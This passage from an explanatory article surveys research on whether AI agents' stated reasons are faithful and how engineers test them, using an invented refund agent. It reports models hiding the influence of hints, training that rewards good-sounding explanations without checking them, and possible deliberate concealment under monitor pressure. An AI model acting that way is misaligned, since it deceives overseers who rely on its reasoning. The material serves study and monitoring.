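Dhoot measured how often models followed a hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often they chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed the hints wrote out how they decoded them.

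This is encouraging for anyone who reads agents' reasoning, with two reservations. The models may have ignored complex hints because they could not decode them or tended not to try, so the result does not show that they would be open about every difficult task. Which tasks require written reasoning also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without writing out any steps, but most of the others could not. Models concealed a hint in fewer than 30% of cases even when they could have decoded it silently. Dhoot warns that this openness could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

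Researchers at OpenAI ask for monitorability, a weaker requirement than full faithfulness. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines it as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the agent's reasoning, its actions or both. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the text, so a faithful account in French is of no use to a monitor that can't read French. An incomplete account can be adequate if the monitor can fill in what is missing. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), by the same group, gives the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication, where a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the working.

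They score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of true cases it flags × share of other cases it clears

Suppose a monitor has to identify refunds in which a customer's threats swayed the agent. If it flags 90% of those refunds and clears 80% of the rest, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

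To calculate this score, the researchers need to know the right answer. They may change the input and see whether the behaviour changes, as in a hint test. They may also choose mathematical problems that only a few known methods can solve, or give an agent an impossible coding task, where passing the tests proves that it cheated. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that, across 24 such environments, monitors did much better when they could see the reasoning than when they saw only actions and answers, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it used more computing power.

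Scores were very low in one environment, which tested whether a monitor could spot reasoning about pleasing the user. This matters for a refund agent because the shop would particularly want to know if a persuasive or angry customer had influenced the agent's decision.

Barez and colleagues and the OpenAI researchers can both be right because they want different things from the text. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating agents is valuable, but a customer disputing a refusal needs the reason for that particular refusal, which an average over many runs cannot supply. How much the text reveals also depends on the task. Most models would have to write down their working to reconcile 200 invoices, so that working is likely to be part of how they reached the result. Comparing 45 days with a return window takes almost no working, so the refund decision is one of the simple tasks where models have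 most often left out what influenced them.

A reason that appears in the text also tells an investigator more than the absence of one. If the refund agent's reasoning contained "version 4 says 30 days, but the customer is upset, so use version 3", the investigator would have a strong lead to test. But the investigator could not rule out the influence of the customer's mood just because the reasoning didn't mention it.

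If an agent's stated reasons leave something out, an investigator can ask about it. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used the hint or had done "something sketchy". This improved monitoring more when monitors could read the reasoning that the model wrote before replying than when they saw only the reply. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users.

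### How training changes stated reasons

A company unhappy with its agent's explanations might try to train it to give better ones. Suppose the shop's reviewers rate each stated reason, and the shop trains the model to earn high ratings. Reviewers like reasons that refer to the current policy. The model can earn a high rating by checking which policy is in force, or by writing "under the current policy" every time without checking. Writing the phrase is easier and the reviewers can't see the difference, so training may well favour it. The explanations would then sound better without any change in the refunds, and the shop would lose the clumsy wording that might have alerted someone to a problem.

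For this reason, OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure directly on its models' chains of thought. Training that rewards only the final answer favours reasoning that helps the model reach that answer, whether or not the reasoning looks good. Guan and colleagues deliberately trained some models with rewards on the reasoning text, and their tests detected the damage to monitorability. In two large training runs without such rewards, monitorability did not fall noticeably, though OpenAI cautions that this is a small sample and that much larger runs might behave differently.

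A model's stated reasoning can leave out its actual reasons even when training does not target the reasoning itself. Young reports that in experiments by Chen and colleagues, training that rewarded answers led models to exploit hints more often, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Limits on the length of the reasoning can also make it a weaker record, because they give the model an incentive to leave things out. Training could also produce a model that deliberately conceals its reasons, which a reviewer who relied on the text would have difficulty noticing.

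Mendi and Bent tried rewarding faithfulness directly. Their model received a reward for each correct decision, plus a bonus if cutting its reasoning short would have changed that decision:

reward = 1 + 0.3 × *d* for a correct decision, and 0 for a wrong one

Here *d* is 1 if the decision depended on the complete reasoning and 0 otherwise. The bonus did not make the reasoning measurably more faithful. The researchers' explanation, based on their filler experiment, is that a model can earn the bonus by becoming sensitive to whether the reasoning is complete, without becoming more sensitive to its content.

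The stated reasons did improve in another respect: after training, the model named the right kind of reason for speaking, such as a factual error in the conversation, 47% of the time, up from 38%. But tests of the model's activations gave no evidence that the reasons reflected its internal process any better than before, although a reviewer would probably have taken the improvement as progress towards an honest explanation.

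Training on decisions alone also made the model less accurate when it had to reason before answering. The model trained this way was the most accurate version when it answered without reasoning, scoring 0.62 out of 1. With reasoning, it scored only 0.37, below the untrained model's 0.54. A company that trained an agent this way and later switched on reasoning to give auditors explanations would get worse decisions.

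Turning on a model's reasoning to audit its decisions can also change those decisions. Without reasoning, the untrained model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent and missed 3% of the moments when it should have spoken. With reasoning, those rates were 23% and 58%. The reasons it wrote in one mode therefore can't explain what it did in the other.

The shop can avoid some of these problems by training on things it can check, such as whether a payment followed the policy in force and whether the stated version number was correct. It can still use reviewers' ratings to choose which explanations to show customers. If it also trains on those ratings, they will probably become a poorer guide to how the agent decides.

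## Testing an explanation by changing the input

The shop can test an explanation of why the refund agent paid by checking what it predicts, whereas reviewers' ratings can't establish the reason. If the agent paid because of version 3 of the returns policy, it should mostly stop paying when an engineer removes version 3 from its context. A counterfactual test checks such a prediction by changing one thing in the input, rerunning the model and measuring whether its behaviour changes. Hint tests work the same way, but the researchers plant the influence themselves, while an engineer investigating a real run has to guess what it might have been.

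### Running the test

The engineer turns the explanation into a prediction that could fail. If the agent paid a refund because version 3 of the policy allows 60 days, it should pay fewer refunds without version 3. "The agent considered the policy" is too vague to test this way. The engineer removes version 3 from the input, changes nothing else, and compares how often the agent pays with and without it. Each condition needs many reruns because the model may act differently on the same input.

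Suppose the customer had also written "I've been a loyal customer for nine years", and a colleague suspects that this swayed the agent. The engineer tests both explanations by replaying the run from the first step with the stored tool results. The (invented) outcomes are:

| Context | Refunds in 30 reruns | Rate | Fall in refund rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24 | 80% | |
| Without version 3 | 2 | 7% | 73 ± 17 points |
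| Without the loyalty remark | 23 | 77% | 3 ± 21 points |

The ranges are 95% intervals. If the engineer repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true difference. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula for two rates p₁ and p₂, measured over n₁ and n₂ reruns:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

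For version 3, the square root is √(0.80 × 0.20/30 + 0.07 × 0.93/30), or about 0.086, and 1.96 times that is 0.17.

Version 3 clearly matters, but the effect of the loyalty remark is uncertain. Removing the remark could lower the refund rate by as much as 24 points or raise it by about 17, so the engineer can't tell the colleague that it had no effect. Narrowing the interval to ± 5 points would take about 520 reruns in each condition, because halving an interval takes four times as many reruns.

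The formula is also unreliable for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that its intervals were usually too narrow. Even with 100 data points, its 95% intervals for a single rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails most obviously near 0% and 100%. For 2 refunds in 30, it gives a range that starts below zero, and for 0 in 30 it gives a range of zero width, as if the agent could never pay a refund. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate. The Wilson interval for 0 in 30 runs from 0% to 11%. Combining Wilson intervals gives a fall of 51 to 85 points for version 3, and almost the same range as before for the loyalty remark.

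The more edits an engineer tries, the more likely it is that one will appear to matter by chance. If 20 edits have no effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one 95% confidence interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The engineer should confirm any surprising result with fresh reruns.

The log shows whether the agent paid, but some behaviours, such as an apologetic tone, need a judge. If that judge is a language model, its errors can make the agent's behaviour appear to differ when it doesn't. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* against running statistical tests directly on such a judge's scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. Arawjo recommends having people label a small sample, estimating the judge's bias from it and correcting the result.

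### What the refund test leaves open

The agent refused in 6 of the 30 unedited reruns, so chance also played a part in the original payment. It still paid twice in the reruns without version 3, so something else can occasionally lead to a refund. The test measures how the agent tends to act on this input, not what happened in the original run.

The result also doesn't show whether the agent followed version 3 or noticed the conflict and favoured the customer, because removing version 3 takes away both the 60-day rule and the conflict. To find out which, the engineer could swap the numbers, so that version 3 allows 30 days and version 4 allows 60. An agent that follows version 3 should now refuse, while one that favours the customer should still pay.

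A longer explanation may contain several claims that need separate tests. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a draft explanation into claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the input of the model being explained. The system marks each tested claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive, then removes or rewrites the refuted ones. The researchers tried it on three programs trained to play Crafter, a survival game. To score an explanation, they had a language model use it to make five predictions about what the program would do in edited game states, then ran the program to check them.

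With this testing, 46% of the predictions from the explanations came true, compared with 20% for the best alternative. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft instead gave 18%, although the text was about as fluent. Even the tested explanations are not dependable, since over half of the predictions from them failed.

### Removing sources from the context

The engineer suspected version 3 because it stood out in a short trace. When a context contains hundreds of passages, software can search for the influential ones by removing each in turn, a method called leave-one-out. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead remove random subsets, with each sentence having an even chance of staying. For each reduced context, they calculate the probability *p* that the model would write its original response. They then fit a simple model to the results:

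log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here *d* is the number of sentences, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* stayed and 0 if it was removed. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which is suitable because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. It also requires fewer removals. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random removals were enough, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

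In tests on two small models, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat leave-one-out and several other methods on question-answering and summarisation tasks. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The method could help find hidden text in a customer's delivery note.

Duplicate sources cause trouble for both methods. Suppose an old help page in the refund agent's context also states the 60-day rule, and the agent pays whenever it has at least one of the two documents.

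| Version 3 | Old help page | Agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Always |
| Present | Removed | Always |
| Removed | Present | Always |
| Removed | Removed | Never |

Leave-one-out gives both documents a score of zero, because removing either one changes nothing. Random removal does better, giving each document a score of 50 points, because the agent pays 100% of the time when that document is present and 50% of the time when it is absent. But a linear model fitted to these rates would predict payment 125% of the time with both documents and 25% with neither. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to work less well when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest testing the fitted model on a few removals that weren't used to fit it, which would expose the problem here.

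*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of agents. If every agent has a clone, removing one agent makes little difference because its clone does the same work. A common remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could join. The two refund documents would get 50 points each. This divides the credit fairly, but if an engineer deleted only one of the documents, the agent would still pay the refund.

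Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. About a fifth of the questions in their main test sample relied on a fact that also appeared outside the listed source. They then masked parts of the documents for questions of this kind that models had answered correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94% correctly when only the listed source was masked, but 53% when every known copy was masked. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the originally correct answers stayed correct when the listed source was masked but not when every known copy was, though each model had only 25 to 32 such questions.

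Yuan and colleagues point out that masking one passage tests whether that passage is necessary, while masking every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact. Neither test shows which copy the model read. An engineer could therefore establish that the refund depended on the 60-day rule without knowing whether the agent took the rule from version 3 or the help page.

Interacting sources cause the opposite error. If the agent issues a refund only when it has both the order record and the 60-day rule, removing either one stops the refund, so each appears to account for the entire refund.

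### Replacing a fact instead of removing it

A model may know a fact from training and give the same answer after an engineer deletes that fact from the context. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) therefore replaced facts with false ones. If the model's answer repeated a date from a passage, they changed that date everywhere in the passages and asked again. The model had used the passage if it gave the new date and had relied on memory if it gave the original.

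Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable answers came from memory. The rate depended on the size of the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the new date was 2 to 5 years from the original and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. In about a quarter of cases, the answer from Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, gave the date from the passage along with the date from memory and a warning that the source looked wrong.

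For the refund, the engineer could change version 3's limit from 60 days to 40. The document would keep its position and nearly the same wording, but it would no longer permit a refund after 45 days. If the agent still paid as often as before, the 60-day limit would be very unlikely to be the reason it paid. A limit of 4 days would be a less clear test, because an agent might refuse to act on such an odd policy.

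### An automated search for causes

The experiments so far begin with a suspected cause or a list of sources. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the whole investigation, including the choice of what to explain. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four stages:

1. It runs the model under study on thousands of prompts and collects 30 responses to each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and about 9% involve tools or system instructions.
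2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for measuring that behaviour.
3. An investigating agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and compares the rates. A separate model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

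In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said that it returned 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, without changing what the code did, the errors fell to 1 in 30. Other names gave intermediate results:

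| Parameter names | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| `max`, `min` | 87% |
| `upper`, `lower` | 57% |
| `a`, `min` | 17% |
| `max`, `offset` | 7% |
| `a`, `b` | 3% |

The agent also ruled out the rest of the script as the cause, because Gemma made the error 93% of the time when given only the function. The two names interact, since replacing `max` alone cut the error rate by about 70 percentage points and replacing `min` alone cut it by about 80, but replacing both cut it by only 83. An investigator who tried just one of these edits would have attributed the error to that name alone.

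The pipeline can also test a model's stated reasons. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning it cited the show's popularity. The show was first in the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The refund agent's search also listed version 3 first, so reversing the two results would be a useful extra test.

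Karvonen and colleagues rely on measured outcomes rather than the written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn the outcomes into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was 15 or less, and discard the cases in between. Discarding these cases makes mislabelling by chance less likely but doesn't rule it out. With 30 responses in each condition, a measured change of 15 points could reflect a true change of 40. They also repeat the experiments and keep only the roughly 90% of claims that hold up.

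A complete investigation cost $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, plus the cost of running the model under study. At that price, the shop could investigate every disputed refund of $180. However, CHIVE looks for behaviour that happens often, and investigating an agent that wrongly pays one customer in a hundred would take far more reruns.

### Tools that read activations

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for a cause without changing the input. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for doing this:

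- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of active features, each with a short description such as "legal language".
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation in ordinary prose.

All three kinds of tool had done well in auditing games, where researchers train a model to hide a quirk, such as a secret goal, and test whether a tool helps an investigator find it. In one game, a model had learned to keep a word secret. Investigators could find the word by picking out concepts that were active as the model began its reply but appeared nowhere in the conversation.

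The new test used behaviours that nobody had trained into the model. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behaviour. It could also make up to five calls to one of the tools. The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
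|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved prediction, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. There was also no improvement with a second model, more tool calls or better prompts for using the tools.

This is partly because the tools rarely connect a cause to its effect. Their outputs usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the transcript. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 edits that changed behaviour. A hidden quirk is easier to find because it can show up in the activations as something that isn't in the prompt. Here the cause was already in the prompt, along with many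 other possible causes.

The outputs could also mislead the predictor. In one case, Gemma had to call a tool that looked up a streamer's goals, although the user hadn't named a channel. It filled in "xqc", which was the default value for a different tool. Changing that default stopped Gemma from filling in "xqc". The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without those descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

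One defence of these tools is that they suggest hypotheses for experiments to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for their top five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to establish whether the defence holds, but for it to hold, a tool has to suggest causes that a capable model wouldn't have guessed without it.

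The researchers see their test as a proxy, because predicting the result of an edit has no practical value in itself when anyone who can run the model can find out what the edit does. The tools matter most where no clean experiment exists, for example when investigators want to know whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. Most behaviours in the study were also simpler than those investigators usually care about. The researchers limited the tools to reading activations, because changing activations would have come close to running the experiment, and they did not cover methods that examine a model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable, but advise treating causal claims based on them as "suggestive evidence".

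### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Investigations also produce training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to each read one of its own transcripts and predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change its behaviour. On new investigations, both improved substantially and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

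Training also helped on hint tests, which were not in the training data. In one test, users asked for a verdict on a personal dispute and gave their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the opinion had affected the verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still under-reported the opinion's influence, identifying it in only 11% of cases.

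This improvement doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The shop could therefore perhaps learn as much by training a separate model on its agent's test results.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effect of edits but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong. Untrained models are also poor at proposing tests of their own decisions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how to change an input so that their answer would change. The models usually proposed large edits that worked. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, they tended to propose one too small to change the answer.

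*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training models so that their behaviour and their descriptions of it agree, which developers can do by changing either one. If the refund agent says that it ignores customers' loyalty but is in fact influenced by it, training might teach the agent to admit the influence or to ignore loyalty. The shop might prefer an agent that ignores loyalty, but the agent's description still wouldn't explain a payment it made before the training.

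### Why agents are harder to test

Most of these experiments change a prompt and measure a single response. In an agent's run, each step adds to the context of later ones, so the result depends on where an engineer makes the edit. If the engineer removes both policies from the context just before step 5, when the refund agent writes to the customer, the agent will still report a refund because it has already paid one. The policies would seem irrelevant even though the payment depended on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem within a single response. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", their method may find no source for the age, because the age follows from the previous sentence.

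The engineer therefore has to make the edit before the decision and let the agent continue from there. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step in an agent's reasoning with a thought that contradicts it, then reruns the agent from that point. The later steps may also differ, so the result includes the effect of all those changes. Without the loyalty remark, for example, the refund agent might search for a different policy. The refund rate could then fall because of the new search results, even if the remark had no influence on how the agent read them. Holding the search results fixed would isolate the remark's direct effect on the decision but miss its effect on the search. Correcting a step in this way can also help locate the cause of a failure, which is a different purpose from testing an explanation.

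Long runs take many model calls to repeat. Testing ten edits with 30 reruns each takes 300 calls if the engineer reruns one step, but 12,000 if each rerun has 40 steps. Small differences early in a run can also lead reruns to take different steps later, which makes the effect of an edit harder to detect.

Running these tests with live tools can have real side effects. If the engineer had run the unedited condition against the live payment service, the shop would have paid out 24 refunds, or $4,320. Replaying stored results avoids this, but an edit that changes the agent's behavior may well lead to calls that have no stored result. Any test copy of a tool that answers those calls must behave like the original, because an agent that gets an error from a fake payment service might look for another way to pay.

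Some edits create situations that could never occur. If the engineer deletes the order record but leaves a later message that quotes the delivery date, the agent sees a date with no source. It may refuse to pay because the context makes no sense, and the engineer would learn little about why it paid originally. Even a small deletion can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. The engineer should check that the agent could plausibly receive each edited context, and read a few of the reruns to see whether the agent remarked on anything odd.

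A company that uses a hosted model also has fewer methods to choose from. It can't use the three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested, because they require access to activations. According to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), hosted services typically don't provide the probabilities that standard removal methods need either. The shop could estimate these by rerunning the agent and counting refunds, but 32 random removals with 30 reruns each would take 960 reruns. Testing a few likely causes makes more sense. An engineer could get both activations and probabilities from an open-weight model, but the findings might not apply to the model that issued the refund.

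## Finding the step where a run went wrong

To run a counterfactual test, an engineer must first choose which step to test. The refund run has only five steps, but an agent that repairs software or researches a question on the web may take a hundred steps before it returns a wrong answer. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the task of finding the step worth testing.

### Reading a long trace

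According to *AgentStepper*, most engineers probably still look for the faulty step by reading the raw log. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Microsoft developers who saved all the messages from a run in one text file and read it afterwards. A single task could produce more than 100 messages, and some were hard to interpret even on their own, such as the output of scripts that the agents had written.

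The researchers then built AGDebugger, which lets a developer go back to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. They tested it on failed runs by a team of five agents. In one run, the agents had to find how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The run took 71 messages, or about 6,400 words. Six people with experience of language models had 15 minutes to find the errors in each run. With AGDebugger, they spent about 10 of those minutes reading before they edited anything.

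The participants found several errors in the baseball run. The web-browsing agent misread a table of statistics, the coordinating agent hadn't told it to sort the table first, and the agents tended to give the figure for a more famous player. The participants described errors equally well with a reduced version of the tool that had no editing. Five of the six preferred the full version, but it doesn't seem to have helped them notice more errors.

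Eight other participants received the list of errors and had 30 minutes to steer a run to the right answer. Only two managed it, and both had edited messages near the start of the run. The others often couldn't tell whether an edit had made any difference, partly because the agents' output varied even without edits. Knowing how the agents worked also helped. Some participants gave the web-browsing agent several tasks in one message, such as visiting three websites, but it could handle only one at a time.

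The twelve people in *AgentStepper*'s study worked with either raw logs or its debugger. The two groups had similar median scores on questions about what an agent had done, 64% with logs and 67% with the debugger. But when they had to find a bug in the agent's software, people with logs succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts and people with the debugger in 6 of 10.

One of these bugs stopped a code change from reaching the files, although the tool reported success. The debugger showed the state of the files after each step, so users could see that the change was missing. Someone reading the log saw the success message and would have found it very hard to tell that it was false, so a better record would have helped them more than careful reading.

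Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, display a coding agent's run as a tree. They gave 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about parts of real runs, half with the tree and half with the agent's ordinary log. People answered 95% of questions correctly with the tree and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. The tree may help less in practice, because finding an unknown fault in a whole run is much harder than choosing from a list of answers about part of one.

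The tree marks failed steps in red, which can mislead. One user investigated three red steps and found that the first was only a rate limit on a search tool, and that the searches worked normally afterward. The refund run would have no red steps.

### Summaries written by a model

A long run can exceed 100,000 tokens, and Huo and colleagues point out that most of them are irrelevant to any given failure. One obvious remedy is to have a language model summarise the trace. *AgentStepper* summarises each message between the agent's software, the model and the tools. It gives a language model the current message and the previous one, and asks for one sentence on what is new, leaving out boilerplate. The researchers think these sentences helped people navigate a run.

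For step 4 of the refund run, such a summary might read "The agent confirmed that the order was within the return window and refunded $180." This follows the agent's own text closely, but "confirmed" suggests a check that never took place, and the sentence omits the two conflicting policies. An engineer skimming a list of summaries would probably move on to the next step. Gong and colleagues found that boilerplate can strongly affect whether a model calls a tool, so leaving it out is risky too.

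The study measured how well people worked with the summaries, but not how often the summaries were wrong. Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 62% of sentences when one research agent summarised several documents, but a trace is a different kind of text, and the error rate for traces could be much lower. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users, who doubted the summaries that agents write of their own work and preferred to see the actions themselves. Summaries are still useful as an index if each one links to the full text and the engineer reads that text before deciding that a step was sound.

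### The decisive step

People who read the same trace may disagree about where it went wrong unless they share a definition. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the one that most later work uses. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistaken action at step *t*, replace it with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if correcting it turns failure into success:

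Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, the decisive step is the earliest of them. In the refund run, the engineer can go through the candidates in turn:

| Correction | Result | Run saved? |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3: search only for current documents | The context contains only version 4, and the agent refuses | Yes |
| Step 4: apply version 4 | The agent refuses | Yes |
| Step 5: send the customer a different message | The shop has already paid | No |

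The decisive step is therefore step 3, the unfiltered search. A reviewer might reasonably blame step 4 instead, because the agent had both rules and paid without checking which applied. Another might blame the policy store for returning a superseded document without a date, but the definition covers only the agents' actions, so the policy store is excluded.

Which step was decisive also depends on what the agent could have done. If the search tool has no filter for current documents, the search at step 3 was not a mistake, and the decisive step is step 4. To check this, the engineer needs the tool definitions from the time of the run.

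Choosing the earliest step is a convention for identifying where a run first went wrong. It doesn't measure blame or establish what would happen after that step was corrected, which matters when a run has several faults. Suppose the refund agent had also misread the delivery date at step 2 and concluded that the order was 20 days old.

| Correction | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date only | 45 days against 60 | Pays |
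| Policy only | 20 days against 30 | Pays |
| Both | 45 days against 30 | Refuses |

If the agent continues on its own after each correction and repeats its other mistake, no single correction makes the run succeed, so the run has no decisive step. But Zhang and colleagues also correct the later actions. On that reading, correcting the date at step 2 is enough, because the choice of policy at step 4 is then corrected too.

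*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by looking for the smallest set of steps that would produce the right output if corrected. Here that set is step 2 and either step 3 or step 4. In practice, the method mostly looks for a single step, because the labels in the standard benchmark give only one.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built that benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks are questions that need web searches, files or calculations. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for the question, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, the hand-built team that Epperson and colleagues also used, and some exceed 100 steps.

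Three experts labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step in each run. This took a total of 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. Sometimes they had to visit the websites an agent had used to check whether the agent had missed the information or the site didn't have it. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to judge which mistake was the most serious. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed.

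The labels are therefore the experts' considered opinions about what a correction would have achieved. If a method selects a different step from the labelled one, it may be wrong, or another expert might have defended that step. A method with a perfect score on this benchmark would reproduce the experts' judgement, including any errors.

The researchers tried three ways of having a language model find the decisive step:

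- **All at once.** The model reads the whole trace and names a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the trace one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

They ran each method with and without telling the model the correct answer to the original question. With GPT-4o, the percentages of runs in which the model named the exact step were:

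| Method | Algorithm-generated, answer given | Algorithm-generated, no answer | Hand-crafted, answer given | Hand-crafted, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

All three methods did worse than chance on the short runs when they weren't given the correct answer. An engineer investigating a known failure usually has the answer, as in the refund case, where the shop knows that the agent should have refused. The columns with the answer therefore better reflect such investigations.

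A model that reads a run step by step must accept every sound step before the bad one. If it wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, its chance of reaching step 30 is 0.95²⁹, or about 23%. Binary search needs fewer judgements, but each has to be right. A run of 64 steps takes six judgements, and a model that is right 80% of the time at each would find the bad step in 0.8⁶, or 26%, of runs.

Reading the whole run at once was poor for finding the exact step but best for naming the agent responsible, which it did in just over half of the runs. It also used the fewest tokens, about 17,000 per hand-crafted run, compared with 88,000 for reading step by step. Combining the two methods, so that the model first named an agent and then checked only that agent's steps, raised exact-step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs to 12.3% but used 149,000 tokens. On the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, the three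 basic methods almost never found the right step.

### Following an error through the run

A mistake early in a run can make every later step look wrong. If the refund agent tells the customer there is a 60-day window, that statement is false, but it repeats a mistake the agent had already made. Several newer methods therefore map how the steps depend on one another before identifying the step where the run went wrong.

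FALAT first describes how the agents should have handled the task, based on the task itself, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final output. It leaves out the intermediate steps so that the agents' mistaken reasoning doesn't influence this description. It then summarises the trace at several levels of detail and picks out steps that depart from the expected behaviour or whose reasoning, action and result are inconsistent with each other.

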